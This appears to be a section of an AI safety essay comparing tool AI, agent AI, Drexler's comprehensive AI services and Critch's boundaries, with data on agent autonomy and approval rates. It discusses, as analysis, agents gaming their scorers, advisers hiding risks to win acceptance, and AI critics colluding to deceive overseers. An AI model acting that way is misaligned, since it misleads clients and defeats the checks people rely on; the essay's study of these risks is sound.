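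*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) reaches a similar view from computer science and philosophy. Chai and Railton argue that acting on an expectation is always also an experiment, because the result may contradict it, and so agency is a core part of how systems become more intelligent. They think the same features make agency a distinctive source of risk. Gwern's notes give an example from YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher called it the site's largest launch improvement in two years and explained that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Yudkowsky had worried about advice chosen for its effect on the person receiving it, and in this case that effect produced the commercial gain.

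### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can decline to take any action except communicating. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. In symbols, let a policy be a rule for what to do in each situation, let $T$ be the set of policies open to the tool and $A$ the set open to the agent, and let $V(\pi)$ be the value of following policy $\pi$. Then

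$$T \subseteq A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

If a longer list includes everything on a shorter one, its best item can't be worse than the shorter list's best item. This is mathematically beyond dispute, and the doubts are all about what the argument leaves out.

Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Both assumptions matter because the proof compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. A learner with more options has more ways to go wrong, and it must use some of its data to learn when to act. Gwern concedes that agents may need more data and much more computing power to train, but expects them to outperform tools in the long run. With a fixed amount of data and computing power, the tool could perform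 better. Gwern also notes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools end up equally intelligent.

The proof does not address safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool's best plan earns a training score of 10 and is worth 10 to its owner. The agent can choose the same plan, or an action that earns 12 by fooling the people who do the scoring but is worth −50 to the owner. Training favours the second option. The inequality holds for the scores, since 12 is more than 10, but the owner is 60 worse off than with the tool. If $V$ counted every harm correctly, the inequality would cover safety as well, because the best agent would reject the harmful action. But someone would then have to write such a $V$, and tool AI was meant to make that unnecessary.

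Being unable to act also has value. A bank's customers can be sure that a program with no access to their accounts won't empty them. They can be less sure of a program that has access but hasn't used it so far, even if the two have behaved identically.

### From chat windows to agents

For a few years the most capable AI systems looked more like tools than one might expect from Gwern's argument. OpenAI released GPT-3, a text predictor, in 2020. ChatGPT (2022) put a similar model behind a chat window, and people read its answers and decided what to do with them. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents even though it was trained only to predict text. Until then, the danger that a tool's internal planning might turn into an agent's had seemed mostly theoretical to Gwern.

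Turning such a model into an agent takes little extra software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, combines each model with a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This is close to the master program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, except that companies now sell it as a product. They have also trained models to work this way, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the result.

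METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this forecast much too conservative.

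The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. That January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another problem: going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

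A time horizon measures difficulty, and METR says it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. It also doesn't cover all kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed evaluations that METR's staff judged not to be useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. So the agents are real, but benchmarks exaggerate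 how much of a working day one of them can take over.

### Who still approves each step

The nearest modern equivalent of Karnofsky's tool is a coding agent that asks permission before each command, which until recently was the default setting in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users switched off all approval in about 20% of sessions when they were new, and in over 40% after 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth didn't jump when new models appeared, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. People may also have grown used to leaving the agent alone.

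Other figures in the same study point the other way. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, as one would expect if approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

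In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making user approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. It switched them to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier is a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only if it passes a safety check. Anthropic explains the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the command in one approval request with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to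 about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. Even so, a refusal rate of one in seven counts against any design whose safety depends on a person reading each output. Another result in the same article supports Karnofsky's proposal better. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. People seem to be poor at reviewing hundreds of small steps but much more willing to dispute a plan, which is what Karnofsky wanted them to see.

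Inside Anthropic, people read even less of what the agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though none of the work measured was fully autonomous. Claude models made these ratings. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

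### Who was right in 2012

People who looked back at the debate in 2023 disagreed about how it had turned out. One participant in an online discussion thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the supporters of tools expected, yet the systems were hardly agents at all. This participant had expected so much general ability to require agency. The same person allowed that Karnofsky had done well on a narrow reading, because he was mainly denying that advanced AI *had* to be an agent. Another participant thought the field was heading for the kind of agents the Singularity Institute had feared, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

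Three years later, that admission looks unlikely. The view that both sides were wrong is still partly right, though. GPT-3 and its successors learned a great deal about the world from existing human text without running their own experiments, which Gwern's argument about intelligence gives little reason to expect. Gwern's economic argument has held up better. Companies turned the models into agents as soon as the models were good enough, and users then removed the approval steps. In 2011, Tallinn doubted that the first general AI would be a tool *and* that nobody would build an agent out of it. That doubt looks well founded, at least about the second condition.

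### Competition, law and liability

The economic argument is a special case of the competition objection that a constrained system will lose out to an unconstrained one that is faster or more capable. It holds only if the constraint puts a system at a disadvantage, some competitor is free to drop the constraint, and whoever drops it gains more than they expect to lose. Drexler later disputed the first condition, claiming that agents add no compelling value over a collection of bounded services.

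The stakes may be highest in AI research itself, because a company that uses agents to build better agents could keep extending its lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers, which is itself a small piece of evidence for the objection.

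Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insisted that the pressure to adopt them would remain. Regulation has limited automation in aviation, where autopilots have flown most of a typical airline flight for decades but American rules still require at least two pilots on board. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the European Court of Justice applied this right to the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores and left the lending decisions to others. The court held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so in effect a system can be more than a tool even when a person formally has the last word.

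Liability may also explain some of the pattern in Anthropic's usage data. Software engineering made up nearly half of all agent actions on its platform in early 2026, and no other field, including finance, made up more than a few per cent. But code is also unusually easy to test and undo, so the data can't show how much of the difference is due to liability. Auto mode reached business customers later than individuals so that company administrators could review it, but Anthropic planned a delay of only about a month. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

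Promises without legal force have held up less well. The American military long said that a person would always make the decision to use a lethal drone. By 2019, Gwern notes, Pentagon papers had begun to describe weapons that people could audit after the fact. The pilot rule is more durable because it applies to every American airline, so none can undercut the others by flying without pilots. Anthropic argued likewise in 2026 that a pause by one AI company would only change who was in the lead, and it called for a mechanism to slow several at once. Some of the researchers who returned to tool AI in 2025 also proposed making it public policy that would bind every developer.

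## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one agent

Drexler thought people would have little reason to build a general agent if a collection of narrower systems could do everything it offered. An engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, he wrote his 2019 report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo saw a parallel between the proposal and that earlier work. Drexler had argued for building nanotechnology as a kind of precise manufacturing instead of as machines that copy themselves. Similarly, he proposed that AI do the work of improving AI without any single system rewriting itself.

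He called the result comprehensive AI services. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a sentence or checking a design for faults. The services are comprehensive if together they can do anything a general AI could do, including developing new services.

### Research as the engine of improvement

Drexler started from the way people already improve AI, through research and development that uses many separate tools, rather than from the older picture of one agent that becomes superintelligent by improving its own code. If AI advances far enough to automate human tasks in general, it will also automate the remaining human tasks in AI research, and each piece of automation will speed up work on the next. By 2017 programs were searching for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define the range of the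 search.

None of these programs needs plans for the wider world. One can propose network designs, another can train them and a third can measure the results, and together they produce a fixed piece of software. A translation program doesn't contain the system that built it and need not learn while it translates. Its developers can collect data from thousands of running copies, train a new version centrally and test it before release. Drexler complained that standard definitions of superintelligence don't distinguish learning from competence. We would still call an expert intelligent if they lost the ability to form new memories.

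This also let him respond to the worry that human reviewers slow everything down. People delay research if they have to approve every experiment, but they can set its objectives or monitor its results without holding it up. He thought basic research could run fast with little supervision because it produces algorithms and tools, which have no effect on the world until somebody builds an application. Applications need much more human guidance, but he counted that as part of the work, since applications are meant to give people what they want.

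Drexler took the reviewers out of the cycle, so their speed no longer limits it in the way Amdahl's law describes. But a monitor may then notice a bad result only after several further rounds have built on it. His argument therefore depends on research products staying harmless until someone applies them, which is more plausible for a training algorithm than for a highly capable trained model.

### General ability without a general system

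Drexler's most concrete example is engineering design. A client who wanted, say, a new spacecraft would deal with a chain of services:

1. A conversational service turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description.
2. Another service turns the description into a technical specification, going back to the client as the objectives become clearer.
3. A group of services generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
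4. A shared library stores useful designs for later projects.
5. Further services screen the finished design and compare it with competing ones. After the client builds it, reports of how it performs help developers improve the next version.

If the project needs a skill that no existing service has, the services that develop other services can build one that has it. So the collection can acquire any skill, though no single service has them all. Drexler remarked that the "C" in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In his view, anyone who says that an AGI could do something that comprehensive services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible. Comprehensive services can therefore do whatever an AGI can, by definition, but the definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a collection and whether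 it would keep up with a single agent.

Unlike a tool AI, the design spreads the searching and checking over many components. Each service searches within its own task, and people or a bounded system, such as a self-driving car, act on the results. Developers limit each service's information, computing time and memory, while rival services and people check its output. The people in charge must still trust that these limits hold when the services work together, and that the checkers don't cooperate with the systems they check.

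### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler predicted that AI services would keep spreading until they covered nearly every task, and that superintelligent services would, or easily could, arrive before superintelligent agents. He also recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern, with guidelines if necessary. He was pleased that his forecast and his advice agreed, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do.

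The recommendation can hold even if the forecast is wrong. If general agents turn out to be easy to build and profitable, services may still be safer, but developers would have to give something up to stay with them. Drexler wrote that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have superintelligent services to help contain such an agent.

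### Why a bounded task might stay bounded

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it as a reason for alarm, but Drexler found it hopeful, since even a highly intelligent system could have a goal as limited as translating one sentence and then stopping. Instrumental goals such as acquiring resources or preventing a shutdown don't help with a task that ends in a second. Drexler noted that Bostrom's argument about such goals assumes final goals that concern the future.

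Bostrom's example of an agent that makes 32 paperclips and then recounts them forever seems to contradict this. Drexler answered that developers optimise services for economy as well as quality, so they penalise wasted effort. Suppose success is worth 1 and another count would raise the chance of success from 0.990 to 0.999. If counting uses no resources, the agent counts again. If each count uses time and computing power worth 0.02, the agent stops, because another count would gain only 0.009.

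The limit works only if someone has counted every resource that matters, because nothing restricts the use of a resource that was left out. This is easy for a translation service, which gets a fixed amount of computing time and nothing else, but much harder for a service that runs a company, because some of the harm it causes falls on people who never agreed to it.

Drexler accepted that an economy of AI services would tend to gather resources, improve its technology and protect itself, as the present economy does. He called these tendencies "tropisms", a term for movements such as a plant's growth toward light, and thought that seeing a single will behind them was as misleading as seeing one behind an ecosystem. He was right that such tendencies can arise without anyone planning a takeover, but they can still do harm.

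### Why a system of agents need not be one agent

Some services would be agents, but Drexler thought the case was extraordinarily weak for the common view that a group of superintelligent agents would in effect behave as one. The theorem that rational agents act as if maximising expected utility applies to single agents, and it barely restricts how even they behave. A program that never acts satisfies its conditions, as does a program that acts only once, because neither can make inconsistent choices.

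A group need not have a common utility function. In a standard example from voting theory, three members choose among plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z; another Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. The group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are therefore circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, even though each member's are consistent.

Omohundro would have expected such a group to lose resources until it reformed itself or a more coherent rival beat it. Drexler replied in effect that some of the conflict is useful to the client. When one service proposes a plan and another is rewarded for finding faults in it, the client employs both because they don't cooperate. The client can also consult either one without the other, which isn't possible with the parts of a single agent.

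This shows that a system of agents *need not* become one agent, which is all Drexler claimed. He said that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally from interactions between services, and that the conditions for avoiding this needed more study.

### Advice with nothing to gain from persuasion

The grim forecast that cured a disease by driving the patient to suicide showed how an adviser could score well by influencing its reader. Drexler's answer, for which he claimed no novelty, was to change what the adviser optimises. Let $m$ be a message recommending a plan, $A$ the event that the client accepts it, and $U$ the value of what happens. An adviser that aims at results overall maximises

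$$J_{\text{overall}}(m) = P(A \mid m)\,E[U \mid A, m] + P(\text{not } A \mid m)\,E[U \mid \text{not } A, m]$$

Here $P(A \mid m)$ is the chance that the client accepts after reading the message, and $E[U \mid A, m]$ is the average value of the result in the cases where that happens. Drexler proposed keeping only the latter:

$$J_{\text{accepted}}(m) = E[U \mid A, m]$$

Suppose a firm wants to cut its energy bill, and ignoring the advice is worth nothing. These invented figures show what each objective favours.

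| Message | Chance of acceptance | Score if accepted | Score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, described plainly | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Best plan, with its risks hidden | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Weaker but more popular plan, described plainly | 80% | 70 | 56 |

The adviser that maximises the overall score hides the risks. If it can't hide them, it recommends the weaker plan because it is easier to persuade people to accept that one. Under Drexler's objective, the best plan scores highest, and hiding its risks doesn't change the score. The objective removes the reward for manipulation without penalising it, so something else would have to make the adviser choose the plain description.

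Drexler's argument rests on his claim that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. This holds if the message changes only how many clients accept, but it can fail if the message also changes which clients accept. Suppose half of all firms are well run and would gain 100 from the plan, and the other half are badly run and would gain 20. If half of each group accepts a plain message, the average gain among those who accept is 60. Now suppose 40% of the well-run firms and only 10% of the others accept a message full of jargon. Four in five of those who accept are now well run, and the average gain rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

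The plan is the same, and the jargon has only driven away the firms that would have lowered the average. Drexler's objective rewards this. The overall objective doesn't, because under it the plain message scores 30 and the jargon scores 21. So an adviser that conditions on acceptance can still gain by influencing its readers.

The repair is to ask what would happen if somebody *made* the plan go ahead, whoever the client is. In the notation of causal inference, with $p$ for the plan and $c$ for the client's circumstances, the two quantities are

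$$E[U \mid A, m] = \sum_c P(c \mid A, m)\,u(p,c) \qquad E[U \mid do(p)] = \sum_c P(c)\,u(p,c)$$

where $u(p,c)$ is the value of plan $p$ in circumstances $c$. The left-hand average is over the clients who accept, and the right-hand one is over all of them. With $do(p)$ the plan scores 60 under either message, and the wording drops out. The two averages also agree if the adviser already knows everything about the client that affects both acceptance and the result. A developer who trained an adviser only on records of advice that customers had followed would get the left-hand version by default.

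The repair also deals with the grim forecast. If "accepting" the forecast means believing it, the forecast does well under Drexler's formula, because the patient who believes it dies as predicted. It does badly if the adviser has to score a treatment that somebody carries out. But then the formula no longer governs how the adviser words its explanation, so Yudkowsky's question about who or what chooses the words arises again. The adviser may also recommend a brilliant plan that no client would carry out.

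Drexler suggested that a system offer clients several options, each with its costs, benefits and risks, and leave out any option that another beats on every count. Clients could then choose without first stating a complete utility function. He conceded that the quality of the options still depends on how well the system assesses them. He also expected competition to favour seductive advisers over honest ones, much as it favours news stories that attract attention over true ones. He thought the leading concern would be people using AI to deceive others.

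### Whether capable systems would collude

Using one AI system to check another works only if the two don't collude in deception. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, encouraged him to write up a way of getting trustworthy answers from untrusted superintelligent systems. Drexler, by his own account, put it off for more than 25 years. He argues that collusion requires particular conditions, which ordinary good design tends to remove.

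| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
| A deception that survives some defectors | A deception that one defector can ruin | Employ several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Give proposers and critics opposite objectives |
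| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | Use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | Little shared knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

Suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of keeping quiet about a deceptive answer. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If they are effectively copies that always choose alike, the chance is still 80%, because the other nine critics do nothing to reduce it.

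So the argument depends most on diversity among the systems. Drexler considered a worst case in which every superintelligent system infers that others like it must exist, and all of them reason their way to the same secret policy. He replied that such systems would also infer that *unlike* systems exist, including critics that gain by exposing them, and would see that collusion was risky. This reply is good if developers have built such critics, but weaker if all the services are versions of one model with different instructions. Somebody also has to judge whether a critic's complaint is justified, which may be as hard as judging the original answer.

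### Leaving strategy to people

Drexler accepted that AI would take over decisions where speed matters, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, because anyone who kept people in charge of them would lose. But he denied that this pressure extends to strategy. He argued that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can take their time choosing a strategy even if it calls for a fast response. American nuclear planners, for example, revise their plans over years and decades, though the plans provide for immediate retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could pick by instinct from a list of good options.

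He also expected senior people to hold on to their authority, which is psychologically plausible. Anthropic's finding that users dispute whole plans far more often than single steps also gives the proposal some support. But Ngo asked what happens once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The firm then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with one consolidated system told to do something like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

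### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's main objection was that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly among weak services. While writing his comments, Ngo relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built up from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. He accepted that an advanced AI might have distinct parts, but he doubted that people could specify or even understand them without falling behind. Systems trained as a whole, which develop their own internal divisions, were already outperforming hand-designed ones. But if any component that does useful computation counts as a service, so does each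 lobe of the human brain, and building an AI from services no longer implies that it is safe.

The problem with strong services is clearest in the service that coordinates the others. Combining services for a new task takes broad knowledge of the world and long-range planning. If the coordinator has goals of its own, it can use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, but this again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

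Drexler's report treats consulting users, selecting systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality as bounded tasks like any other. He added that a general agent would have to perform the same functions internally, so combining them in one system makes them harder to see without making them simpler. He also thought critics who imagined cutting a unified mind into pieces had the problem backwards, since engineers normally start with pieces and put them together.

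These replies show that the functions exist whatever the architecture, but not that people can keep them separate and understandable without losing performance, which Ngo doubted. Neither side could settle this by argument, because it depends on which training methods work best.

### Other objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2019) raised related doubts about the report in *Book Review*. He noted that some tasks, such as planning the defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and that people manage them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler's answer, as Alexander understood it, was that a system with such general knowledge would still provide a service and need not be an agent. Alexander wondered whether agents might still be easier to train, for instance by letting AI systems compete in simulated worlds, and so arrive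 first, perhaps unnoticed. He also couldn't see why Drexler expected so little pressure to build agents if they would be more effective.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report, was more sympathetic. He thought Drexler's scenario was more likely than any single alternative because it extended existing trends, but probably not more likely than all the alternatives combined. He thought the scenario was most likely to fail if someone discovered a single general learning algorithm, because somebody would then build a general agent to gain economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

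Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, also disputed Drexler's claim that general agents would add little value. One reviewer tried to answer Dai by working through how AI services would cure cancer, and concluded that people would have to divide the problem into goals they could check, which might delay the cure by hours or months. The reviewer thought most people would accept the delay, but was unsettled by how close the decision seemed. The safety of the arrangement then depends heavily on human judgement about which tasks to assign.

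The economist Robin Hanson had long argued that no single AI project would suddenly leap ahead of the world, because innovation seldom comes in big lumps. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) observed that Drexler made a similar argument about the lumpiness of *tasks*. Small tasks don't imply small innovations, because work may divide into thousands of small services even though one discovery makes all of them possible.

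In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) supposes that automating each task costs $1 trillion. Companies would then automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If general intelligence instead costs $999 billion to create and each task then costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. After a long period of being able to automate almost nothing, companies could soon automate almost everything. This would leave much less of the time Drexler was counting on to learn from early mistakes, even if no agent took over the world.

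### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. In July 2023, when GPT-4 was in wide use, Drexler reviewed his claims one by one. He thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from what he had expected.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialising easier, since developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training or just instructions. He pointed out that the models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which supported his separation of learning from action. They could also predict what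 people approve of, as he had forecast, and developers were using AI feedback to train other AI. On collusion, he argued that developers could make copies of a model differ through training and prompting, and that memory and communication between them were optional.

He also conceded that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his 2019 argument that packing general abilities into one system would add complexity for no benefit. He took them as evidence that general agents were easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. A model without goals of its own could still play the part of an agent with goals, including one that plans to conquer the world. But he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent was more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones, and he expected people with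 bad intentions to be the main threat.

Some readers thought this kind of defence too generous to the original model. A commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that AI was moving toward one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than one would expect from Drexler's writing. The commenter was right about the technology. When a company uses one model as its translator, programmer and critic, the services are separate only in that the model does separate jobs, so they lack much of the diversity that the collusion argument depends on.

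Drexler's forecast about research has held up best since then. AI models now lead a growing share of Anthropic's research, and the improvement has come through an organisation's research process rather than from one program rewriting itself. His least accurate claim was that general agents offer "no compelling value". Companies were selling general agents, and customers were buying them, long before AI services became comprehensive. Drexler was relying on the opposite order, in which people would already have superintelligent services to protect them when the first general agents arrived.

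## Boundaries: specifying what an AI must leave alone

Tool AI and comprehensive AI services are both proposals about what kind of system to build. Neither precisely specifies what the system must not do to people. Drexler's penalty on wasted resources, for instance, protects only the resources that someone has remembered to count. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch asked what any AI system should leave alone. A good answer would tell designers what limits to set, whether they were building a tool, a service or an agent.

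Critch's answer was the boundary, the part of the world that separates the inside of a living system from its environment and carries influence between them. He writes it as «boundary» to distinguish it from an arbitrary rule or social norm. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) lists Critch's examples, including a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network's firewall and a national border.

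### Four parts of the world

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the viscera, $V$, which are the system's interior, such as a cell's chemistry or a person's organs and thoughts
- the active boundary, $A$, which the interior mostly controls, such as a person's movements and speech
- the passive boundary, $P$, which the environment mostly controls, such as the light on a person's retinas
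- the environment, $E$, which is everything else.

Ideally, the environment affects the interior only through $P$, and the interior affects the environment only through $A$. In statistics, a set of variables that separates two other sets in this way is called a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about one side tells you nothing about the other. Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence.

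Because a rock also has a surface, Critch further requires that a living system's boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep the system going, including its ability to make such decisions. He represents this with a decision rule that takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. The rule has no access to $E$, so it can describe the system perfectly only if nothing leaks in. Critch is asking how accurately the rule predicts what the system does, so it doesn't have to be a rule for choosing well. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agent-like.

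### Measuring a leak

Critch measures inward leaks as infiltration and outward leaks as exfiltration:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

The subscript $t$ marks the moment, and $\phi$ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. $\text{Agg}$ is some way of combining the results for all moments, such as the average or the maximum. $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is conditional mutual information, the amount that $Y$ tells you about $X$ if you already know $Z$. It equals

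$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. So infiltration is how much better you could predict a system's next interior state and actions if you could look at the environment as well as at the system. Exfiltration is how much better you could predict what happens outside if you could look at the interior.

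Suppose someone tosses a fair coin outside a person, and nothing about the person predicts the result. The infiltration depends on how the result reaches the person's interior.

| Route from the coin to the interior | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Straight in, copied exactly | 1 bit |
| Through perception | 0 bits |
| Straight in, with the wrong result one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Straight in, with the wrong result half the time | 0 bits |

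In the first case, the next interior state is uncertain by one bit until you look at the coin, and then it isn't uncertain at all. In the second case, the result reaches the passive boundary at one moment and the interior at the next. By the time it gets inside, anyone who knows the state of the boundary can already predict it, so looking at the environment adds nothing. The noisy copy still leaves some uncertainty after you look at the coin:

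$$-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

The infiltration is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A copy that is wrong half the time gives the interior no information about the coin.

Seeing a coin land heads puts the same bit in a person's brain as a device that sets the brain to "heads", but only the device bypasses the senses. Exfiltration separates speech from mind-reading in the same way. It is one bit if a scanner copies a one-bit thought straight into the environment, and zero if the person says the thought aloud.

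However, bits don't measure harm. If the coin decides whether somebody receives a lethal dose of radiation, its result adds at most one bit, while warmth from a sunny window may carry in far more information and do no damage. Averaging can also hide a rare event. One exact copy in a thousand moments gives an average infiltration of 0.001 bits but a maximum of 1 bit. The decision rule covers some of the harms that counting bits misses, because a lethal dose ends the person's decision-making however few bits it carries.

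### Boundaries before preferences

Critch treated boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, whereas the usual view is that an AI should respect boundaries because people want it to. An AI would have to know a bacterium's preferences to satisfy them, but it could respect the bacterium's boundary just by leaving its membrane intact. Critch hoped that the same would hold for people and for humanity as a whole, which he counted as a living system that an AI should let continue.

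Critch argued that boundaries are easier to agree on than preferences. Human preferences vary, and many are hard to explain to anyone who doesn't share them. Boundaries need only concepts such as information and causation, which very different minds could arrive at separately. He therefore guessed that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. He called this speculation, though he thought some version of it could be proved. He also cited the Belmont Report, the American code of ethics for research on human subjects, as a case where a powerful and knowledgeable institution had accepted a duty to respect people's autonomy.

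Critch also used the idea to restate older problems in AI safety, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it. On his account, people's thinking about whether to correct the AI has a boundary around it, and the AI must not change their decision by tampering with what they see or think.

### A minimal ethic

David Dalrymple (davidad online) wanted to use boundaries to state what the first very powerful AI systems must not do. In a January 2023 comment quoted in Lakin's compilation, he called defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite target for AI safety. He thought it far less ambitious than loading human values into a machine.

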